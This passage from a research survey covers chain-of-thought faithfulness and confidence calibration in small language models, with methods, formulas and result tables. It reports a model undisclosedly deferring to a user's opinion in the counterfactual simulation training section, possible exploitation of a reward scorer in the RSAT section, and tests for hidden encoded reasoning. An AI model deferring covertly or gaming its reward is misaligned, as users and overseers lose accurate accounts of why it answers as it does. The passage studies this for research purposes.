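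Bhambri and colleagues also used a chi-squared test to check whether correct rationales and correct answers were independent after training on incorrect rationales. The statistic was 0.34 for Qwen and 2.93 for Llama, both below the 3.84 needed to reject independence. They conclude that the two are independent, but failing to detect a link doesn't prove there is none, and Llama's result is fairly close to the threshold.

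They hypothesize that the models learn the structure of the rationales and ignore the meaning. Another, more direct explanation is that a student trained on wrong rationales with right answers has to disregard the rationale to reduce its loss. The results show that small models can learn to do this, but they don't show that ordinary distillation teaches them to.

### Rationales that people find easier to follow

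A companion study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on CoTemp QA. It compared four kinds of training data, all with correct answers: DeepSeek-R1's long rationales, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those rationales, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's answer, and the short template rationales.

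Three of the four students, all except Qwen3-8B, were most accurate when trained on R1's rationales. The template rationales did worse than the other three kinds. A hundred people, 25 for each kind, rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. R1's rationales scored 3.3 for helping people understand the model's conclusion, compared with 4.9 for the template rationales. People also found R1's more mentally demanding (4.7 against 2.3).

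This doesn't show that being hard to read helps a student learn, because R1's rationales are also much longer and work through several candidate facts, while a template rationale states one classification and quotes the relevant facts. The ratings measure plausibility, even where the study calls it "faithfulness", because participants judged whether the text had gaps and matched the supplied facts, and couldn't tell how the model had reached its answer.

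### Fine-tuning without rationales

Developers also fine-tune models on questions and answers alone, which gives them no practice in connecting the two. In an early study, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) examined how this affects faithfulness. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions (MedQA), commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) or mathematical word problems (GSM8K), and tested them on all three plus a second medical set, MedMCQA. Only the GSM8K training data included reasoning steps.

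Three tests measured how much each model's answer depended on its rationale by altering the rationale and counting how often the answer stayed the same. Two of them kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and either removed the rest or replaced it with filler. In these tests, more unchanged answers suggest a less faithful rationale. The third test paraphrased the later steps, so an unchanged answer counted in the rationale's favour, because the wording shouldn't matter.

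Faithfulness fell on average across the four datasets, but the study shows the size of the fall only in charts. The decline was concentrated in Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, after training on MedQA or CosmosQA, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 barely changed. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because it includes only one small model and the two much larger ones come from a different developer. GPT-4's faithfulness also had less room to fall, since its answers depended little on its rationales before training.

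Fine-tuning also made the rationales worse. For a question about a man with a painful eye, the original Llama model wrote six relevant steps that pointed to herpes simplex, then chose herpes zoster. After fine-tuning, it wrote at every step, in almost the same words, that the patient had pain and blurry vision and that this was serious. Cutting such a rationale short can hardly change the answer, because it contains nothing that favours any option. Part of the measured decline may therefore come from emptier rationales rather than from the model not using informative ones.

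Later work suggests that the content of the training data matters. The distilled models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested had been trained on full rationales, and they changed their direct answers after writing out their reasoning much more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models did. This suggests that they depend more on the written reasoning. But models trained to write at length before every answer may also give unusually poor direct answers, which would make such changes more frequent. The medical distillation study found that training on full rationales can still make the models' reasoning steps less accurate.

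### Teaching the answer to follow the rationale

Several groups have changed the training objective to strengthen the link between rationale and answer. They often define faithfulness more narrowly than this report does. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025), for instance, counts a rationale as faithful if a judge model finds that it supports the student's answer, a test that a post-hoc rationale can easily pass.

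Wang and colleagues tried to fix both the teacher and the student. Their teacher, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, sees the correct answer $a^*$ and writes a rationale for it. To keep the rationale relevant, they compare each candidate token's probability under the correct answer with its probability under a wrong or blank answer $a'$:

$$G(t_i) = \log \frac{P(t_i \mid q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid q, a', t_{<i})}.$$

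The teacher then picks the token with the highest sum of its ordinary probability and $G$. For example, one question asks whether the writer Sam Harris worships Shiva, and the answer is no. With ordinary decoding, the teacher wrote that Harris is a Hindu and therefore does not worship Shiva. With this method, it wrote that Harris is an atheist. To use hypothetical numbers, if "Hindu" has a probability of 30% whichever answer the teacher is given, its $G$ is 0 and its score is 0.3. If "atheist" has a probability of 20% given "no" and 2% given "yes", its $G$ is 2.3 and its score is 2.5, so the teacher picks "atheist". In a human evaluation of 100 rationales, the share that supported the answer rose from 48% to 63%, though the annotators agreed with one another only moderately well.

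For the student, they added counterfactual training. The teacher writes a rationale $r'$ for a wrong answer $a'$, and the student learns to give that answer after reading it. This adds a term like $-\log P(a' \mid q, r')$ to the loss. The same question now has different answers depending on the rationale, so the student can't rely on the question alone. A keyword in the input marks these examples so that the student doesn't learn to give wrong answers in general.

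To measure the result, another model, called a simulator, was trained to predict the student's answers with and without the rationale. If it predicts 60% of the answers from the question alone and 78% from the question and rationale together, the score is 18 points. The table compares 3-billion-parameter students trained with ordinary distillation and with the full method.

| Dataset | Simulator's gain, ordinary | Simulator's gain, SCOTT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SCOTT |
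|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 10.6 | 17.9 | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| StrategyQA | 19.4 | 29.4 | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| CREAK (fact-checking) | 16.2 | 21.9 | 79.9% | 78.5% |
| QASC | 41.4 | 45.3 | 65.0% | 63.5% |

Accuracy fell slightly on three datasets. A simulator's gain does not prove faithfulness, because a rationale that simply states the answer would also help the simulator. To measure dependence on the rationale more directly, the researchers replaced half the tokens in each rationale with random ones. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 12.3 points for the ordinary student and 61.0 points for the SCOTT student. That would leave the SCOTT student below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so strong dependence lowers accuracy when the rationale is bad.

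*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) introduces FRODO, which uses two small models. One writes the rationale, and the other reads the question and the rationale and gives the answer.

The writing model first imitates rationales from GPT-3, then learns from pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). Each pair contains a correct rationale $r_w$ and a worse one $r_l$, which either leads to another answer or is irrelevant. The loss is

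$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(r_w \mid q)}{\pi_0(r_w \mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(r_l \mid q)}{\pi_0(r_l \mid q)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the correct rationale relative to the worse one. Plain imitation, by contrast, gives the model no examples to avoid.

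The answering model has three objectives. It learns to give the right answer after a correct rationale and the wrong answer after a misleading one, as in SCOTT. It also learns to score the right answer higher after the correct rationale than after the misleading one, by at least a set margin. If the margin is 1 and the scores are 3 and 2.5, the loss for this third objective is 0.5.

Using models with 770 million parameters, Paul and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 5 points on each of four datasets compared with ordinary distillation, for example from 59.4% to 64.2% on QASC. To measure how much the models' answers depended on the rationales, they supplied rationales that GPT-4 had written for an altered question and recorded how far accuracy on the original question dropped. The drop grew from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA, but only from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel, a set of two-option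 questions about everyday physical relationships.

Dividing the work doesn't force the answering model to use the rationale, because it also sees the question and can still take the shortcut. The test may also overstate how much the model relies on rationales in normal use, because it resembles the training, in which another model also supplies a misleading rationale.

### Training a model to admit what changed its answer

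Greater dependence would not make a rationale mention the Stanford professor whose opinion prompted it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train for that directly, using the same kind of planted cue as the hint test:

1. The model answers a two-option question with a cue, such as a user's opinion, and again without it.
2. A simulator reads the first rationale and answer and predicts the second answer.
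3. If the prediction is wrong, the original, untrained model rewrites the rationale to state the cue's influence more accurately.
4. The model trains toward rationales that lead to correct predictions ($r^+$) and away from those that don't ($r^-$).

With $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the answers that go with the two rationales and $x$ for the prompt, the loss for one example is

$$-R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\bigl(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\bigr).$$

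The weight $R$ is larger when the rationale changes whether the simulator's prediction is correct, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss agreed and called the act minor, without citing the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered that it wasn't. The training is meant only to make the model disclose when it defers to the user, not to stop it from deferring.

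The main measure combines two rates: how often the simulator detects a cue's influence when there was one (recall), and how often it wrongly reports an influence (false alarms). The combined score is

$$\sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}.$$

On a set of logical entailment questions, recall for gpt-oss rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, that increase in recall would raise the score from 34% to 92%.

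The only small model in the study, Qwen3-4B, improved from 35% to 61% on cues it had not trained on. A 235-billion-parameter model in the same family also started at 35% and reached 70%. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points, which Hase and Potts attribute to leaving correct answers out of the training objective.

The training worked much less well for cues that argue against an option, raising the largest model's score on them only from 53% to 57%. On more general changes to a question, such as asking about the least instead of the most, the simulator improved by about 2 points on some datasets and not at all on MMLU. The models learned to report a familiar kind of influence, which is useful but far from a general ability to explain their answers.

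### Rewarding evidence instead of form

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, provide the broadest test on small models, with six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answer questions about tables and must cite the cells that support each step. They first imitate 900 examples by Claude Opus 4.5. They then train by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes eight responses to a question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The reward is

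$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{citation}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{support}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{brevity}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

These terms cover the answer's overlap with the correct one, whether the cited cells exist, whether they support the step, whether the model cites too many, and a penalty for breaking the required format. A separate model estimates the support term as the probability that the cell contents imply the step.

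After imitation training alone, about 99% of the outputs had the right format, but the average support score was only 0.224. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 0.826, with scores from 0.480 for the smallest Llama model to 0.977 for Qwen2.5-7B. It also improved answer quality by an average of 0.09 on a word-overlap score from 0 to 1.

The same model scored support during training and testing, so the students may have learned to exploit the scorer. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy reply that support fell sharply, to 0.117 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.031 in Llama-3-8B, when they removed it from the reward. But a model that had learned to exploit the scorer would show the same drop. Some students also ended up writing a single step per answer, and restating one cell is an easy way to score well. No people checked the results. Even a perfect score would establish soundness, meaning that the cited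 cells support the text, but not that the model used those cells to choose its answer.

The researchers conjecture that imitation teaches the surface form of a rationale but not the relationship between claims and evidence. The gap between 99% and 0.224 is consistent with this, but it could have another cause. The researchers checked Claude's examples for valid format, real cell references and the number of steps, but not for whether the cited cells supported the claims. If the support was often weak in those examples too, the students may have imitated them accurately.

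## Why writing a rationale makes a small model more confident

A student model that imitates expert rationales also picks up their assured tone, which a reader may take to mean that the model is sure of its answer. Researchers use "confidence" to mean this tone, the score a model states when asked how sure it is, such as "90%", or the probability it gives the letter it picks. A rationale can affect each differently, so it matters which one a study measured.

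A model's stated confidence can conflict with its behavior. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked three large models from 2024 to rate their confidence in their direct answers from 0 to 100. On 187 questions about cause and effect, Mistral Large 2 was right 68% of the time and gave 86% of its answers a score of at least 95. When they told it to think again carefully, it kept only 13% of its answers. Token probabilities only partly explained the models' stated scores.

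### How an argument raises the probability of its own conclusion

The rationale becomes part of the model's input, so an argument for one option can raise that option's probability. In the sidewalk example, the false claim about salt moved the model from 67% sure of salt to 79% sure of sand. Nothing in the calculation checks whether the claim is true. In the text that models learn from, conclusions usually agree with the arguments before them, so an argument for sand makes the letter for sand a likely continuation even if the argument is bad.

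The effect should be strongest when the rationale states the answer outright. For example, a rationale may calculate a car's average speed as 360 ÷ 5 = 72 km/h when option (b) is "72 km/h". The model then only has to find 72 in the list, so it will give (b) a probability close to 100%. That probability mostly reflects how clearly the text points to (b), not how likely the calculation is to be right.

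Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. They tested for it in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that answer questions about images. On 3,900 questions where the rationale of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model contained its final answer, they blanked out every mention of that answer and recalculated its probability. They measured how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect order. The score was 0.498 for direct answers and 0.141 after a rationale. Blanking out the answer raised it to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

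The answers in this test were words rather than letters. The result was less clear on a mathematics dataset, where blanking out random tokens also had a large effect. Two other findings support the explanation. The answer's probability rose at nearly the same rate during right and wrong rationales. Confidence was also lower with longer rationales, so length alone can't be the cause.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

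A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence, usually ten groups of equal width. For each group, they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then average the gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

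In this invented example, a model answers the same 20 questions twice and gets 14 right each time.

| Method | Confidence group | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 50–60% | 8 | 55% | 4 (50%) | 5 points |
| Direct answer | 70–80% | 8 | 75% | 6 (75%) | 0 points |
| Direct answer | 90–100% | 4 | 95% | 4 (100%) | 5 points |
| With a rationale | 70–80% | 4 | 75% | 2 (50%) | 25 points |
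| With a rationale | 90–100% | 16 | 97% | 12 (75%) | 22 points |

For the direct answers, the error is (8 × 5 + 8 × 0 + 4 × 5) ÷ 20 = 3 points, or 0.03. With a rationale, it is (4 × 25 + 16 × 22) ÷ 20 = 22.6 points, or about 0.23. The model's accuracy is the same as before, but its confidence has risen.

ECE can miss a serious fault. A model that gives every answer 70% and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0, although its confidence can't help anyone find its mistakes. The Brier score is sensitive to this, because it compares each confidence $f_i$ with the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

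$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

The model that always gives 70% scores 0.21, where 0 is perfect. Another version of the score adds up the squared errors for all the options in a question, so it runs from 0 to 2. The sidewalk answer scores about 0.2 on that version before the rationale and 1.4 after it.

### Seven models on 57 subjects

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence on letter probability in *Multiple Choice Questions*, which they have since revised. They gave seven models the questions from all 57 MMLU subjects, asking once for only a letter and once for at least three steps of reasoning before the letter. The table shows each model's calibration error on all questions and on those where it picked the same option both times.

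| Model | All, direct | All, with a rationale | Same answer, direct | Same answer, with a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

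All seven models gave their chosen letter a higher average probability after writing a rationale. They also became more accurate, which can offset the rise in confidence and probably explains why the error fell slightly for the two GPT models. On questions where a model picked the same option both times, its accuracy did not change, so only the change in probabilities could affect the error. On those questions, the error rose for all seven models, most for the two Llama models.

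Fu and colleagues also found that confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because models are already more confident when they are right, which leaves less room for an increase, and because the set of questions a model gets wrong changes when it writes a rationale. The increase on wrong answers is still a practical problem. In subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, rationales barely improved accuracy and often reduced it, while the models became much more confident in their wrong answers.

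In one of their examples, the model must pick which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction: stridor (noisy breathing), bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), severe wheeze or a rash. The model first lists a rapid heartbeat among the symptoms. It then calls all four options symptoms, justifying bradycardia by saying that anaphylaxis "can cause a rapid heartbeat to slow down". That leaves no option to choose, but the rationale ends, "However, the correct answer is" bradycardia. This is the right answer, and the model gave it a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly.

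Fu and colleagues conclude that confidence can rise even when the reasoning gives the choice no useful support. The rationale in their example is unsound, since its steps rule out the option it picks. But it opens by mentioning a rapid heartbeat, which is evidence that a slow heartbeat is not a symptom, and that sentence alone may have raised the probability of the chosen option. The example therefore shows that a higher probability can follow a bad argument, but it doesn't show that the text had no influence.

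### Reasoning models that state a score

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, seem to find the opposite. They compared six models trained for long reasoning with ordinary versions of the same models on six datasets. Each model reasoned its way to an answer, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. (Two of the six have identical figures throughout the main results, probably through a copying error. Leaving one of them out makes it 27 of 30.)

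Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence scores in models with about 32 billion parameters. Both the ordinary and the reasoning models wrote rationales, so the study compares two kinds of rationale, whereas Fu and colleagues compared a rationale with none. The two studies agree where they overlap. Yoon and colleagues cut the rationales short at regular intervals and asked for an answer and a score each time. On one set of factual questions, the ordinary models had their best Brier score before they had written anything and a worse one by the end, while the reasoning models improved as they wrote.

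They edited the rationales of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to find out which parts of a long rationale help. The table shows the results on trivia questions. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Rationale | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
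| Only the steps that support the answer | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When the rationale argued only for the final answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as it was with no rationale. Wan and colleagues found this kind of rationale in small models with strong first beliefs. Considering and rejecting other answers apparently gave the model some evidence about how secure its own answer was. Without hedges, the model's confidence scores were too high, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. The hedges seem to have lowered an overconfident model's scores in general, without showing which answers deserved more doubt.

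The type of rationale doesn't fully explain why the two studies differ, because training a model to reason at length doesn't make its answer probabilities reliable. Welch and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained for reasoning. On visual mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 80.3%, but the ranking score of the answer's probability fell from 0.432 to 0.011, barely better than random ordering. When they prompted ordinary models to reason and then asked whether the answer was correct, the probability of "yes" did not rise systematically in the same way.

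The difference between the measures is therefore probably the main explanation. A model can express doubt for several paragraphs and then commit to an option. By that point the answer letter is easy to predict, but a stated confidence score can still reflect the earlier doubts.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence and the chance of being right had an average correlation of 0.94 in five large reasoning models and 0.48 in the other models, which include Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and training.

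*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Distillation on long rationales cut the calibration error on graduate-level science questions from 0.469 to 0.244, but raised it from 0.625 to 0.719 on short factual questions. On two factual datasets, the distilled model declined to answer 102 times, compared with 1,136 for the original model. The error counted only attempted questions, so part of the increase may come from hard questions that the original model had skipped.

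*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning made large models more confident on questions they got wrong at every reasoning depth. This doesn't contradict the overall improvement that Yoon and colleagues found, because on questions a model always gets wrong, higher confidence can only make its results look worse.

### Stated scores and tone in small models

These benefits may be smaller in small models, since Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. Multiple-choice questions can also distort the scores, because the options hint at whether an answer is right. The ordinary models in their study tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest one.

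Small models state poorly calibrated confidence scores even without a rationale. *CaliDist* (2026) reports average calibration errors of about 0.19 for Phi-4-mini and 0.23 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of MMLU questions, one at a time. Qwen3-4B's calibration error was 0.65, the same as that of a model that stated 90% for every option when only a quarter of the options are right.

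Some of this overconfidence comes from presenting the answer as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models each option either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. Average stated confidence was higher when the option appeared as the model's reply, by 8 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 12 for Gemma-3-4B and 20 for Qwen3-4B. The study used no rationales, but a rationale is also the model's own text, so the same bias could make a model trust its own argument more than an identical one from a user.

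The letter probabilities of direct answers were also inflated. Calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma-3-4B after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. These figures cover all four options, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Fu and colleagues, but they show that a rationale often adds to existing overconfidence.

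Whether a rationale sounds decisive or hesitant is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to rate how decisive each step of a rationale sounded, from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.83 on competition mathematics, where it got 63% of the answers right. It still scored 0.68 on a set of very hard expert questions, where it got only 6% right.

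Gani and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on long rationales from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while an estimate of internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern. They conclude that such training makes a model sound more cautious, but that this caution doesn't reflect its real uncertainty. However, this estimate comes from the probabilities of the tokens in the rationale, and a model trained on hesitant text may give a word like "wait" a high probability even when it is unsure of the answer. Their different methods of estimating internal confidence also often gave conflicting results for the same rationale.

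### Choosing a better measure

Neither an assured tone nor a high letter probability after the rationale is good evidence that a small model's rationale is sound, and they are even weaker evidence that it is faithful. A probability of 99% may mean only that the text ended clearly in one option. The probability does carry some information, since Fu and colleagues describe a coherent but wrong argument after which the chosen letter had 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. But a gap that small is hard to use in practice, and it comes from selected examples.

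A model's activations may be a better guide to whether its answer is correct than the confidence it states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe on a reasoning model's activations was well calibrated on factual questions when the model's stated scores were not. Training Qwen3-14B to state the probe's scores cut its calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of questions, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on other kinds. This method requires access to the model's activations and further training, and Qwen3-14B is above the size limit for a small model.

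A simpler method is to generate several rationales for the same question and count how many end in the most common answer. Welch and colleagues did this with ten samples. Prompting the model to reason improved this agreement measure's ranking score on three of their four datasets, including from 0.345 to 0.684 on the visual mathematics problems. On the fourth, which asked models to identify pet breeds, the score fell from 0.525 to 0.264.

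Measuring confidence by agreement between samples can also make a model look less sure than it should be. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that on mathematical word problems, the most common answer was almost always right even when it won by a small margin. Overstated confidence is more dangerous for multiple-choice questions. A model that strongly favors one answer letter, or consistently repeats the false claim that salt helps ice form, can pick the same wrong option in all ten samples.

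## Testing a rationale by cutting, corrupting or erasing its steps

A model that picks the same wrong option after ten different rationales may have relied on all of them or on none. Counting how often the samples agree can't settle this, but editing the rationales can help. If the text drives the answer, changing the text should change the answer. Suppose a researcher edits the rationales $r_i$ for $N$ questions into new versions $r_i'$, and $a(q, r)$ is the option the model picks after reading question $q$ and rationale $r$. The share of answers that change is then

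$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[a(q_i, r_i) \neq a(q_i, r_i')\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't. This is a measure of dependence, and its meaning varies with the kind of edit.

### Four edits from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described four edits that many later tests build on. In one of their examples, an algebra question, the model must find what percentage of Huhulians, an invented people, own at least four TVs, given that 30% own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. In its rationale, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, then picked that option.

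The researchers cut each rationale off after a certain sentence and made the model answer immediately. They started with no sentences and added them back one at a time. If the model gives the same answer at every cut as it does with the full rationale, the answer may have been settled before the model wrote any reasoning. Frequent changes in the answer make this kind of post-hoc reasoning unlikely.

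To insert a mistake, the researchers had another model rewrite one sentence with an error, then let the original model continue from there. In the TV question, 24% became 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The changed answer is evidence that the model didn't ignore its written reasoning. But on multiple-choice questions, the test can miss such an effect. The option closest to 6% was 7.2%, the model's original answer. If the model had picked it again, the test would have recorded no effect even though the model had used the false figure.

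Paraphrasing a rationale tests whether its exact wording carries information that human readers can't see. A model reworded the beginning of the rationale without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the new wording. If accuracy stays the same, such hidden information is unlikely to explain why the rationale helps. The researchers reworded only the beginning because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, which the original model could repeat.

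The last edit replaces the entire rationale with a row of dots. Each extra token gives a model more computation before it answers, so a rationale might help merely by being long. If the dots don't raise accuracy, extra computation alone can't explain any benefit from the rationale.

Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice tasks and 100 rationales per question. The dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly reduced it. This was good evidence that, at least for that model, the rationales did not help through a hidden code or through length alone. They intended each test to rule out one way a rationale could be unfaithful, and they acknowledged that they had no independent record of the model's real reasoning to check the results against.

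### The area over the curve

Cutting a rationale at several places gives a curve. Let $m(x)$ be the share of answers that match the final one when the model has read a fraction $x$ of its rationale. The area over the curve (AOC) is

$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - m(x)\bigr)\,dx.$$

For example, suppose that after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the text, the answer matches the final one in 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100% of cases. The gaps from full agreement are 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 points. Joining the measurements with straight lines gives average gaps of 17.5, 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 points over the four quarters of the text. Their mean is 10 points, so the area is 0.10.

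A rationale with three sentences allows fewer cuts than one with six, so the researchers calculated a separate area for each length $n$ and combined them:

$$\text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n\,\text{AOC}_n,$$

where $w_n$ is the share of rationales with $n$ sentences. If 75% have four sentences and an area of 0.10, and 25% have six and an area of 0.30, the total is 0.15. The weights come from the model's own output, so two models can get different totals merely because one writes longer rationales.

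A single area also doesn't show where the changes occur. If the matches were 20, 100, 100, 100 and 100%, the area would again be 0.10, but the model would change 80% of its answers without the rationale, compared with 20% in the first example, and would need only the first quarter of it. Publishing the whole curve is therefore better.

The table shows the results of the 2023 study. For inserted mistakes, the horizontal axis is the share of the text before the mistake.

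| Task | Area, cutting | Area, mistakes | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, with a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC, harder questions | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
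| ARC, easier questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the last three tasks, the rationale changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. The areas were only weakly related to how much the rationale improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-largest area, although the rationale raised accuracy by only one point. Lanham and colleagues took this to suggest that a rationale can be faithful without being useful.

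AQuA and LogiQA are also the two tasks on which the model did worst. A model that gives two options nearly equal probability may switch between them after almost any change to its input, so part of a large area may reflect unstable answers rather than use of the reasoning. Replacing the rationale with unrelated text of the same length would help distinguish instability from use of the reasoning.

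### Partial rationales with controls

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues included that kind of control in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested five reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on GPQA Diamond (198 questions with four options each) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions with up to ten options each). They cut each rationale off at every tenth of its length, made the model answer at each cut, and recorded the probability it gave each answer letter.

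They also replaced the rationale with three other texts of the same length: random tokens, a rationale for a different question, and the original tokens in random order. The table shows how each complete text changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no rationale.

| Text supplied | Qwen3-4B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rationale | +23.6 | +18.2 | +29.2 | +18.1 |
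| Its tokens in random order | +9.3 | +5.1 | +6.7 | +4.7 |
| Rationale for another question | +3.0 | +1.9 | −6.2 | −7.2 |
| Random tokens | +4.2 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

Most of the gain therefore came from the rationale's question-specific content, not its length or style. Shuffling the tokens preserved some of the gain, perhaps because the shuffled text still included the name of the favoured option. This result is strong evidence that these small models use their rationales, although their direct answers may be unusually poor, as with the distilled models. Ballon and colleagues say that they measured the text's effect, not its faithfulness.

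One of their results shows that a model's answer can depend on the text of its rationale for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose until it had read 90% of its rationale and then fell. About 27% of its rationales contained a formatting command that draws a box around the answer. On MMLU-Pro, the model picked A after 68% of the rationales with this command and 11% of those without it, and its accuracy was 34% with the command and 72% without it. A cutting test would count these changes as dependence on the last tenth of the rationale, although much of that dependence was a bias toward the letter A triggered by the formatting command.

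These tests also show more dependence on the rationale when the model must answer immediately after the edit than when it can keep reasoning and recover. Ballon and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B partial rationales that had led Qwen3-4B to a wrong answer on MMLU-Pro. When Qwen3-8B had to answer at once, it repeated the same wrong answer 46% of the time and was correct 22% of the time. When it could continue reasoning first, it repeated the wrong answer 34% of the time and was correct 38% of the time.

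### Do late steps matter less?

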